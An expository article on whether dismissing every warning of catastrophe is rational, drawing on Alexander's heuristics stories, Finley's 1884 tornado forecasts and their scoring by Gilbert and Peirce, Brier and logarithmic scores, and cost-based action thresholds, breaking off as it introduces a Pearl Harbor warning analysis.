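# Dismissing catastrophe warnings as a class: accuracy, error costs and irreversible misses

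## The rule of dismissing every warning, and its four outcomes

The dismissal rule is the policy of rejecting every warning of catastrophe without examining it. Its followers can point out that people are always forecasting epidemics, crashes or the end of the world, and that nearly all of these forecasts have been wrong. Someone who follows the rule will therefore be right nearly every time, but will also reject every true warning. Whether the rule makes sense is a question partly for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly for decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

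Few people state the rule outright, and more often they fall into it by habit. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes several people who do this, including a security guard at a pillow shop. He sometimes hears a noise and checks for robbers, but it is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. A building like his might be robbed once every decade or two, and he could retire without ever meeting a robber. His new policy is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander argues that it makes him worthless as a guard, because a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it could replace him.

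Another story is about the queen of a volcanic island. The volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year, regardless of what happened the year before, and the early signs are slight changes in the colour of the lava or the smell of the sulphur. Some advisers read these signs as honestly as they can and occasionally tell the queen that the lava looks odd. Others always say that the volcano is quiet, and because the queen promotes whoever turns out to be right, they end up with all the posts. Five hundred years later, under another queen, the lava looks odd again, the sulphur smells different and the ground begins to shake. Each time, the advisers tell her that nothing is happening, and then the eruption kills everyone. Unlike the guard, who chose the dismissal rule himself, both queens consulted people they took for experts, who applied the rule for them.

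In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a real guard is worth more than Alexander allows. The guard's presence deters robbers and satisfies the insurance company. Unlike a rock, he will also get up if someone shouts "Stop! Thief!", however many times the wind has fooled him. Both points are fair, and the second helps define the dismissal rule. A guard who ignores a rattle but responds to a shout is using a strict screening rule, one that heeds only the warnings that pass a stated test. The dismissal rule has no such test and would ignore the shout too. Deterrence is a separate matter, because the guard's presence deters robbers however he responds to noises.

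Heeding a warning here means carrying out the protective response it calls for, which is a walk round the building for the guard and may be an evacuation for the queen.

### Disbelieving, not acting, not looking

"Dismissing" a warning can mean believing that it is false, declining to act on it, or declining to look into it. People often do all three together, which makes them easy to confuse in argument. But the guard might be almost certain that he heard the wind and still walk over to check, because the walk would only briefly interrupt his crossword. A queen might think an eruption quite likely and still do nothing, because she has no boats.

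A poor record strongly supports disbelief. If one warning in 1,000 is true, and someone knows only that a new warning belongs to the same class, she should be 99.9% confident that it is false, but she does not know that it is. The philosopher David Lewis (1996) made this point with a lottery in *Elusive knowledge*. The more losing tickets there are, the more justified a ticket holder is in believing that she will lose, but however many there are, she does not know it, because she might win.

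Whether to act on a warning depends both on how likely it is to be true and on how much harm would come from ignoring a true warning or heeding a false one. A person can therefore be 99.9% sure that a warning is false and still have reason to heed it, or be much less sure and have reason to ignore it.

Lewis's account of knowledge also applies to declining to look. He thought that everyday knowledge always involves ignoring some possibilities of error, and he tried to say which ones a person may properly ignore. One of his rules is that nobody may properly ignore the possibility that is actually true. By that rule, the guard was wrong to ignore robbers on the night of the robbery, even though the odds were the same as on every other night. Lewis conceded that a person may be unable to tell which possibilities he can properly ignore, so the rule works better as a test of what the guard knew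 than as advice about when to get up. Lewis also considered, in a footnote, a "Rule of High Stakes", which is more useful as advice. Under this rule, a person may properly ignore few possibilities when an error would be especially disastrous.

Philosophers have debated the refusal to investigate most directly in a related case, conspiracy theories. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, Charles Pigden rejects what he describes as the usual advice, that people should neither believe such theories nor investigate them. He treats this as advice about how to form beliefs, since people often can't choose what to believe but can choose whether to make a habit of discounting a whole class of claims. He argues that the habit isn't justified just because most conspiracy theories are false. Theories of any kind are more likely to be false than true, and he thinks it would be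 silly to give up theorising for that reason.

The argument applies only partly to warnings. It shows that a low share of true cases doesn't by itself settle whether to look, but warnings of catastrophe could still be so much worse than other claims that looking is a waste of time. Pigden grants that such a difference would make dismissal sensible. Keith Harris, another philosopher in this debate, distinguishes particularists, who want to assess each conspiracy theory individually, from generalists, who allow assessing them as a class. The dismissal rule goes further than a generalist has to, because a generalist can start from suspicion and let the evidence in a particular case overturn it, while someone who follows the rule never looks at the evidence.

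### The four outcomes

A warning is either true or false, and someone following a rule either heeds or dismisses it, which gives four possible outcomes. Their standard names come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses.

| | The warning is true | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule heeds it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The rule dismisses it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

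In the simplest form of the theory, described by Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) in *Beyond detection rate*, an observer decides whether a faint signal is present or there is only noise. The observer answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. The same four outcomes apply when the observer chooses an action instead of giving an answer. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and either drives or cycles to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling on a wet day is a miss.

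Four rates summarise how a rule performs:

- The base rate is the share of warnings in a class that are true.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, counting hits and correct rejections together.
- The detection rate is the share of true warnings that the rule heeds.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of false warnings that the rule heeds.

If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

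accuracy = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

Dismissing every warning makes *d* and *f* both zero, so the rule's accuracy is 1 − *p*. This accuracy depends only on the share of warnings that are false, so it doesn't measure the skill of the person who dismissed them.

The base rate, meaning the share of warnings that are true, is easy to confuse with the frequency of the catastrophe. The queen's volcano erupts about once in 1,000 years, but the base rate also depends on how often her advisers warn her. If they report odd lava once every ten years on average, and never fail to report it before an eruption, about one report in 100 is true. An eruption that nobody predicted doesn't appear in the table. The base rate also depends on what is counted as one case. A former lifeguard, commenting on thezvi's post, recalled checking the pool every 15 to 30 seconds and estimated the chance that someone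 was drowning at any one check at something like 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the commenter reckoned, a lifeguard who was right 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die.

"Hit rate" has two meanings. In everyday speech, a forecaster's hit rate is the share of her calls that were right, which is accuracy, and the dismissal rule scores close to 100%. In signal detection theory, the hit rate is the detection rate, and the rule scores zero. People can therefore disagree about whether the rule has a good hit rate even when they have all calculated correctly.

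The detection rate can also mislead on its own. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, compares two people in a memory test who must say whether they have seen each word before. The first recognises 70% of the old words and wrongly claims to recognise 5% of the new ones. The second recognises 75% of the old words but wrongly claims to recognise 24% of the new ones. The second person's higher detection rate may come from a greater readiness to say "old" rather than a better memory. Similarly, a rule of heeding every warning would have a perfect detection rate but would ignore the evidence just as the dismissal rule does.

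Skinner and Giesbrecht make a related point about people who watch for rare targets over long periods and catch fewer as time passes. The watchers may have become worse at telling signal from noise, or they may have begun to demand stronger evidence before they respond. If they raised hardly any false alarms to begin with, researchers can't tell which happened. Similarly, the queen's advisers have never raised a false alarm, so she can't tell from their record whether they see the signs and keep quiet or no longer know how to read lava.

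### One thousand warnings

Suppose 1,000 warnings of catastrophe arrive and exactly one is true. Someone who follows the dismissal rule rejects them all. Someone who follows the screening rule tests each warning and heeds those that pass. The test passes 80% of true warnings (its detection rate) and 5% of false ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the expected results.

| | Dismissal rule | Screening rule |
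|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 0.8 |
| Misses | 1 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49.95 |
| Correct rejections | 999 | 949.05 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | about 95% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |

Ten such batches would contain 10,000 warnings, ten of them true. Someone using the screening rule would heed eight of the true warnings and about 500 false ones. Dismissing every warning would avoid all the false alarms but miss all ten true warnings. The table counts errors without measuring the harm they cause, though the harm from the one miss in each batch may matter most.

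These numbers are assumptions. Nobody has shown that a real test for warnings of catastrophe catches 80% of the true ones. The 99.9% comes from a story, and thezvi "very much" doubted it. He wasn't sure that someone who rejected every odd-sounding claim about Covid treatments, for example, would be right even 90% of the time. The dismissal rule is highly accurate because true warnings are rare, so its accuracy falls if they become more common. If one warning in ten is true, the dismissal rule is right 90% of the time and the screening rule 93.5%.

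A better screening rule would narrow the gap, but it would have to be extraordinarily good to close it. In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Jonathan Adler (2005) imagined a factory where one widget in 1,000 has a defect. Smith stamps every widget "OK" without using his detector, and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Jones tests each widget carefully with hers, and gets three in 1,000 wrong. When his manager threatens to fire him, Smith offers to bet, at even odds, on any widget where he and Jones disagree. If Jones's error rate is the same for sound and defective widgets, about three in four of the widgets she rejects are sound, so Smith would win most of these bets. But she also catches 99.7% of the defects, and Smith catches none.

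Adler was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. By that standard Smith does better than Jones. Yet Adler held that only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound, because she would have noticed if it had been defective, whereas Smith would have stamped it anyway. In a footnote he invited readers to imagine airplane security guards who work like Smith. Most passengers would prefer a guard who works like Jones, but Smith is still the more accurate of the two.

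A defender of the dismissal rule can reply that every rule of thumb leaves something out. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines a heuristic as an efficient mental process that ignores part of the information, and ignoring information can be sensible. The dismissal rule ignores everything about a warning except that it is a warning of catastrophe. Whether that is sensible depends on what psychologists call ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people use it. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) measures that fit by how far the heuristic attains a goal, and *Ecological rationality and its contents* (Todd, Fiddick and Krauss, 2000) likewise judges success by practical goals in a particular setting. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss add that simple heuristics are often wrong, and that what matters is whether they are wrong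 more often than methods that use more information. By that test the dismissal rule is better than the screening rule, because it is wrong once in 1,000 warnings and the screening rule about 50 times. But if the goal is to be off the island when the volcano erupts, the dismissal rule never attains it, and which goal should count is in dispute.

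## Why accuracy rewards never raising an alarm

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes. From March to May of that year, he studied the morning and afternoon weather maps. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, he predicted whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. When he checked the results, he treated these predictions as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the forecasts into one table.

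| | A tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. He published his accuracy by month and district. According to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, he claimed between 95.6% and 98.6%, with some districts at 100% for all three months.

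A month later *Science* printed a letter in which "G" pointed out that most of these successes were forecasts of no tornado. G wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and still be right 95% of the time. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's own data that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert, though he knows of no proof.

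Gilbert's imaginary forecaster follows the dismissal rule. She makes 51 errors to Finley's 95, but all 51 are tornadoes she failed to warn of, and Finley warned of 28 of them.

The two forecasters differ only on the 100 occasions when Finley warned. He was right on 28 of those, and she would have been right on the other 72. A forecaster who gives warnings is more accurate than one who never does only if more than half of the warnings come true. Finley achieved this in one of his four batches of forecasts, the 8-hour forecasts for May. Eight of his ten warnings in that batch came true, so his accuracy was 98.6%, against 97.5% for never warning. In the other three batches most of his warnings were false, and he would have been more accurate if he had never warned.

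A forecaster who wants the highest accuracy should never warn of a tornado that she thinks is less likely than not. That would be sensible if a missed tornado did no more harm than a false alarm.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's scores

Gilbert thought Finley had gone wrong by treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. His first alternative, the "ratio of verification", leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado:

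28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

Some of those 28 hits might have been luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings given at random would have produced about 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both parts of the fraction to get a "ratio of success":

(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

Someone who never warns has no hits, and no lucky hits to subtract, so she scores zero on both measures.

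The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another score that November. He imagined that an infallible witness had answered some of the questions and an ignorant witness, answering at random, had answered the rest. The infallible witness's share then measures the forecaster's skill, and it works out as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

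Finley's results are about what one would expect if an infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and an ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "tornado" at random about one time in 18. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is zero both for a forecaster who never warns, whose rates are both zero, and for one who always warns, whose rates are both 100%.

Hazen objected to the new scoring in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*. He complained that a tornado just outside the district Finley had named counted against Finley twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. He also doubted that every tornado had been reported, so some of the false alarms might have been hits. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, Gilbert's ratio of verification gave 15%. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and got 49%. He objected to comparing the forecasts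 with the chance of a tornado on any day of the year, because he thought the real task was to forecast for perhaps 50 days on which tornadoes were very likely. Counting only those days would raise the base rate, so a forecast of "no tornado" would be right less often.

Gilbert and Peirce also gave Finley very different scores for the same forecasts, mainly because they penalised false alarms differently. Under Peirce's score, each extra hit adds 1/51 and each extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one hit offsets about 54 false alarms. That ratio depends only on how rare tornadoes were in the data, not on how many people a warning might save or how much work it would interrupt.

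Peirce offered a further measure that puts those consequences in. Let *g* be the gain from a correct warning and *c* the cost of a false one. In the form given by *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, the measure is

average profit = (*g* × hits − *c* × false alarms) ÷ number of forecasts.

Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. Suppose a correct tornado warning saves $1,000 and a false one costs $100. Finley's forecasts are then worth (28 × $1,000 − 72 × $100) ÷ 2,803, or about $7.40 each. If a correct warning saves only $200, they lose about 57 cents each. Never warning earns nothing, so it is worse than Finley's forecasts in the first case and better in the second. His forecasts break even when a correct warning saves about 2.6 times what a false one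 costs. The ratio of savings to cost also determines how probable a tornado must be before a warning is worth issuing. Murphy reports that a writer named Nichols recognized this in 1890, arguing that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast.

Medicine now uses both of Peirce's measures. Beh points out that the skill score is identical to an index Youden published in 1950 for diagnostic tests. Dividing the profit measure by *g* gives what medical statisticians call "net benefit". Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treat Youden's index as a measure of accuracy and net benefit as a measure of usefulness.

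Medical researchers also use never acting as a baseline. In *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer after transplants, a prediction model has to beat both treating everyone and treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero. *Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* cites Gigerenzer's argument that mammograms for women without symptoms may be less valuable, and possibly less accurate, than always predicting "no disease".

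To use the profit measure, somebody has to supply *g* and *c*, and the radiotherapy paper concedes that in most applications nobody knows or can measure them. Using accuracy avoids this problem only by counting the two errors as equally bad.

### Forecasts stated as probabilities

An adviser who can say "there is a 1% chance" doesn't have to choose between raising an alarm and keeping quiet. Statisticians have two common ways to score such forecasts. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

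Suppose the volcano on the queen's island erupts once in 1,000 years, and the lava looks odd in 100 of those years, including the year of the eruption. The table shows the total penalty for each of four advisers, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Yearly forecast of an eruption | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1.000 | unlimited |
| Always 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 13.8 |
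| Always 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.9 |
| 1% when the lava looks odd, otherwise 0% | 0.990 | 5.6 |

All four advisers look almost perfect compared with someone who said 50% every year, who would have a Brier penalty of 250. A squared error can't be larger than 1, so an adviser who says 0% every year loses one point in a millennium, however many people the eruption kills. The adviser who reads the lava does better by only a hundredth of a point.

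The logarithmic score separates them much more clearly. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero receives an unlimited penalty if it happens, and no number of quiet years can make up for it. Even a forecast of one in a million brings a penalty of 13.8 points, more than twice the total for the adviser who reads the lava. But her 0% forecasts would earn the same unlimited penalty if the volcano ever erupted in a year when the lava looked normal, so she would be wiser to give a probability slightly above zero.

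These results bear on a disagreement between Alexander and Mowshowitz. Alexander described a futurist who denies that anything will ever change, and claimed that this man would be the best futurist of all once all the Brier scores and "Bayes points" were added up. Mowshowitz replied that the first big change would make the man's Brier score "explode" and that he would lose all his Bayes points.

If "Bayes points" means the logarithmic score, Mowshowitz is right about them, at least for a futurist who forecasts 0% or very close to it. Mowshowitz is wrong about the Brier score if big changes are as rare as eruptions, because one miss in 1,000 forecasts raises the average by only 0.001. Alexander's claim isn't quite right either, because even under the Brier score the futurist loses very slightly to a rock with "1 IN 1,000" written on it. The futurist gets the best score only if the scoring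 stops before the first surprise, or if everyone else exaggerates the risk.

Big changes may be more common than that. Mowshowitz points out that several countries have recently moved towards dictatorship, that cryptocurrency became a large market, and that anyone who denied flying machines were possible was badly wrong after Kitty Hawk. If one predicted change in ten happens, the futurist's average Brier penalty is 0.10, while a rival who says 10% every time gets 0.09. Anyone who knows the subject should do better still. Mowshowitz adds that it often isn't clear what "nothing ever changes" predicts. For example, a futurist who says that no country of five million people will become a dictatorship in the next ten years is predicting a change from recent history.

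### How never-warners get the posts

A logarithmic score would penalize an adviser who always puts the chance of an eruption at zero, but only after an eruption, and he may well retire before there is one. If the yearly chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a 40-year career without one is 0.999^40, or about 96%. The chance of 500 years without one is still about 61%.

An honest adviser who reports odd lava in about one year in ten has only about a 1.5% chance of going 40 years without a false alarm. Suppose the queen starts with equal numbers of honest advisers and advisers who never warn, and dismisses each adviser after their first false alarm. After 40 years without an eruption, about 98 or 99 of every 100 advisers still in post will be people who never warn. Judging advisers by their errors is enough to produce this result when false alarms come much sooner than misses, even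 if the queen doesn't want it and no adviser is dishonest.

Alexander suggested this as one reason experts come to rely on such rules. He thought laziness and embarrassment might also play a part, since it is more humiliating to be wrong when a rock would have been right than to miss something everyone else missed too.

Mowshowitz puts more of the blame on the queen, who said she wanted to know about eruptions but punished people for telling her about them. In his version, the rock reads "TELL THE QUEEN THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". He imagines some volcanologists trying to compromise by keeping quiet about a 1% chance but speaking up at 10%, 25% or 50%. They still lose, because they are busy studying the volcano while their rivals throw parties, play politics and take over the hiring, and because the queen punishes them every time they speak up.

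He suggests several things she could do instead. She could ask other experts whether a warning was reasonable given the evidence, and reward it if it was, even if no eruption followed. She could work out how often alarms should go off and become suspicious if there were none for a generation. She could set up three departments that don't talk to each other, and punish any that stayed silent when the other two warned her. Or she could have someone leave strange-smelling material near the volcano and see who reported it.

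The smell test looks the most useful because it measures the detection rate without a 1,000-year wait. But it shows only whether the advisers notice smells, not whether the smells predict eruptions. The three departments would help only if at least two were still looking. If all three had adopted the same rule of never warning, the queen would have nobody to punish.

Choosing advisers who never warn does less harm when nobody can predict the disaster. Mowshowitz gives the example of a shaman who forecasts hurricanes by throwing bones. Her warnings come at random, so over time she would score about zero on Peirce's skill measure, the same as someone who never warns. On his profit measure she would do worse, unless the gain from a lucky hit outweighed the losses from all the false alarms. The queen's mistake was serious because some of her volcanologists could read the signs, though imperfectly.

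### When all the advisers agree

Advisers who follow the same rule can also make the queen overconfident. In Alexander's example, a rule justifies 99.9% confidence that nothing will happen. Someone then consults several experts, who all claim to have further evidence for this, and her confidence rises to 99.999%. But the experts were only using the rule she already had, so she should have stayed at 99.9%.

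The difference is larger than it looks, because the chance of disaster has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Two good advisers could justify that drop. If each were ten times as likely to say "quiet" before a quiet year as before an eruption, and they had reached their views independently, their agreement would make an eruption about 100 times less likely. But an adviser who says "quiet" whatever the lava looks like is just as likely to say it before an eruption as before a quiet year, so his opinion is not evidence, and neither is the agreement of a whole council of such advisers.

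Mowshowitz thinks this is mostly the listener's fault. Once he knows that a simple rule is right 99.9% of the time, he expects experts to agree with it, so their agreement should barely change his mind. If an expert volunteered that there was nothing to worry about, he would probably become slightly less confident, because the expert had felt a need to say so. He worries more about a rule that is right only 90% of the time. Expert agreement is useful there because it confirms that he has chosen the right reference class (the set of past cases to compare this one with), but he may still give it too much weight.

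This is good advice for someone who knows that the experts are following a rule. In Alexander's story the queen doesn't know, because her advisers keep their rock secret.

### Taleb and Tetlock on forecasting tournaments

If a spotless record is such weak evidence about an adviser, one might hope to find good advisers by testing them on other questions, as forecasting tournaments do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a research programme that identified "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. In 2022 Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and several colleagues attacked the programme as a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*, which sets out both positions.

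Tetlock and his co-authors report that Taleb's group accused the programme of using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chances of extreme events, when it should have used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with them. They think two worries lie behind the charge. The first is that small gains in everyday accuracy are worth nothing if the forecasters miss the disaster. Someone might get 10% better at predicting next year's global temperature and still overlook a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise. The second is that the usual measures of forecasting skill become unstable, and eventually meaningless, where a few extreme events account for most of the harm.

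Tetlock and colleagues answer that the tournaments were never meant to estimate such chances. The organisers wanted questions that would soon have a clear answer, and chose ones that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and colleagues compare dismissing such results because they don't cover catastrophes to dismissing a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because the patient still can't see predators miles away.

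Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb's group can't do without probabilities. The group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and calls for precaution only against a particular class of systemic risks. But somebody still has to decide which claims are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues think this requires judging how likely they are, whether or not anyone states the probability. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

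They concede, though, that they expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They say nobody has tested whether superforecasters can forecast extreme risks well, or knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. It might take centuries to find out who judges such risks well, and even then the evidence would come from only one run of history. For rare disasters they recommend other measures, including the logarithmic score.

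So the tournaments can't show whether anyone is good at spotting a 1 in 1,000 disaster. They also don't support dismissing every warning. If a third of the events in a tournament happened, someone who answered 0% every time would have an average Brier penalty of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Even if superforecasters kept all their skill on rare events, they would raise many false alarms. In a rough illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, a superforecaster can catch half of the true threats with a 16% false-alarm rate, while an ordinary forecaster would need a 31% rate to catch as many. If only one threat in 1,000 is real, the superforecaster still raises about 320 false alarms for every hit. Her accuracy is about 84%, so the queen would replace her with someone who never warns and is right 99.9% of the time.

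Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether knowing the briefers' track record would have made him more likely to act. That record would have needed to include their probabilities, because briefers who answered only yes or no and wanted to maximize their accuracy would have said "no pandemic" whether they thought the chance was 1% or 10%.

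## How the costs of the two errors decide when to act

Every response to a warning has its own action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which heeding the warning does less harm on average than dismissing it. If briefings had raised the president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, he would have had reason to change course only if some response was worth taking at 10% but not at 1%. Stockpiling masks might have been worth it at 1%, and shutting the schools might not have been worth it even at 10%.

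### The action threshold

Suppose a response costs *C* whether or not the warning is true, and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise cause a loss of *L*. Someone who heeds the warning pays *C*. Someone who dismisses it pays nothing if it is false and *L* if it is true, so if the warning has a probability *p* of being true, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Heeding is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which means when

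*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose it costs the guard's employer $1 to have him walk round the pillow shop and check a noise, and an undisturbed robbery would cost $5,000. The guard should check if the probability of a robber is above a threshold of 1 in 5,000. If one noise in 1,000 is a robber, he should get up, even though he will find nothing 999 times out of 1,000. If a robbery would cost only $500, the threshold rises to 1 in 500 and he should stay in his chair.

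Responses can also fail. If this one works only with probability *e*, someone who heeds the warning pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The threshold rises to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

If robbers get away with the pillows half the time even when the guard gets up, the $5,000 robbery has a threshold of 1 in 2,500. When *e* × *L* is smaller than *C*, the threshold is above 100%, so the response wouldn't be justified even if the threat were certain. A queen without boats is in this position, because ordering an evacuation would cost something and save nobody.

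*C* should include any harm the response itself causes. The calculation also needs a value for *p*, and some critics say no one can give one for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### What 1,000 warnings cost

The comparison of 1,000 warnings, one of them true, counted errors but not their costs. If each response costs 1 and always works, and a miss costs *L*, then dismissing every warning costs *L* and heeding every warning costs 1,000. The screening rule heeds 50.75 warnings on average and misses a fifth of the true ones, so it costs 50.75 + 0.2 × *L* on average.

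| Loss from one miss | Dismiss everything | Screening rule | Heed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 60.75 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | **70.75** | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **250.75** | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,050.75 | **1,000** |

Dismissing every warning gives the smallest loss when *L* is below about 63. The screening rule gives the smallest loss from there to about 4,746, and heeding every warning does above that. Each policy's accuracy is the same in every row.

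A warning that passes the test has a probability of 0.8 ÷ 50.75, or about 1 in 63, of being true, and a warning that fails still has a probability of about 1 in 4,746. Under the action threshold, a warning that passes is therefore worth heeding only if a miss costs more than about 63 times as much as a response, and one that fails only if a miss costs more than about 4,746 times as much.

So dismissing every warning has the lowest expected cost only if even the most credible possible warning stays below the threshold. Pointing out that 999 warnings in 1,000 are false doesn't justify the rule, because that figure describes the average warning rather than the most credible ones. If the test were as accurate as the detector that Adler gave Jones, which is wrong three times in 1,000 on true and false cases alike, about one in four of the warnings that passed would be true. Dismissing everything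 would then have the lowest expected cost only if a miss cost less than about four times as much as a response.

This condition holds exactly only if examining a warning costs nothing. If each examination costs 0.1, the screening rule costs another 100 per batch, and dismissing everything has the lowest total cost until *L* reaches about 188. A person who gets many warnings, each tedious to check, can therefore have a sound reason to ignore them all, even though a few would have been worth heeding if she had known which.

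### How strong the evidence must be

Signal detection theory expresses the same threshold in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false. The screening test passes 80% of true warnings and 5% of false ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. Multiplying the odds that a warning is true before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

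A false alarm costs *C* more than a correct rejection, which costs nothing. A miss costs *L* − *C* more than a hit, because someone who heeds a true warning still pays for the response. If *p* is now the base rate, before anyone has looked at the evidence, heeding is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [*C* ÷ (*L* − *C*)].

The first bracket is the odds against the warning, and the second is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If one warning in 1,000 is true, the odds against are 999 to 1. If a catastrophe costs 11 times as much as the response, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and acting requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. A pass on the screening test is much weaker evidence than that. If the catastrophe costs 101 times as much as the response, the required likelihood ratio falls to about 10, and a pass is strong enough.

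People who say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence are right that rarer catastrophes need stronger evidence, which is the effect of the first bracket. But the more harm a miss would do, the less evidence is needed, so a catastrophe that is ten times rarer and ten times worse than another needs about the same evidence.

### Stricter cutoffs and better tests

Researchers often draw a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Dismissing every warning gives the bottom left corner, and heeding every warning gives the top right. Choosing at random which warnings to heed gives a point on the straight line between those corners. A useful test gives points above that line.

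Suppose the screener gives each warning a score for credibility and heeds those above a cutoff. If the scores of true and false warnings follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the rates of 80% and 5% already used, then other cutoffs would give these results:

| Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost per 1,000 warnings if *L* = 50 | Cost if *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
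| Strict | 1% | 56.4% | about 32 | about 4,400 |
| Medium | 5% | 80% | about 61 | about 2,050 |
| Loose | 20% | 95% | about 203 | about 700 |

When a miss costs 50, dismissing every warning costs less than screening with the medium cutoff, but screening with the strict cutoff costs even less. When a miss costs 10,000, screening with the loose cutoff costs less than heeding every warning. Each blanket policy looked best only because it was compared with a single cutoff.

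Moving the cutoff changes how many warnings the screener heeds but doesn't make her better at telling true ones from false. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also misses some true warnings. Only better evidence, or a better reading of it, raises the detection rate without adding false alarms. On the graph, this moves the whole curve towards the top left corner, and Jones's detector is almost there. Someone who dismisses all warnings after a run of false alarms has set the strictest possible cutoff, which may have been the wrong remedy if the problem was that nobody could tell true warnings from false ones.

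If the strength of evidence for true and false warnings follows bell curves, a warning can be arbitrarily convincing, so some warning would always be worth heeding if the catastrophe costs more than the response. Real evidence usually has a limit, because even the best-placed witness can be mistaken or lying. If one false warning in 100 looks as convincing as the best true ones, no likelihood ratio can exceed 100. In a batch with one true warning in 1,000, no warning could then be more than about 9% likely to be true, and dismissing them all would have the lowest expected cost if a miss cost less than about 11 times as much as a response. Much of the disagreement about the dismissal rule could be about this limit.

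### The warning before Pearl Harbor

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. They imagined an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division who must decide when to tell her commanders that Japan's aircraft carriers are about to strike a particular target.

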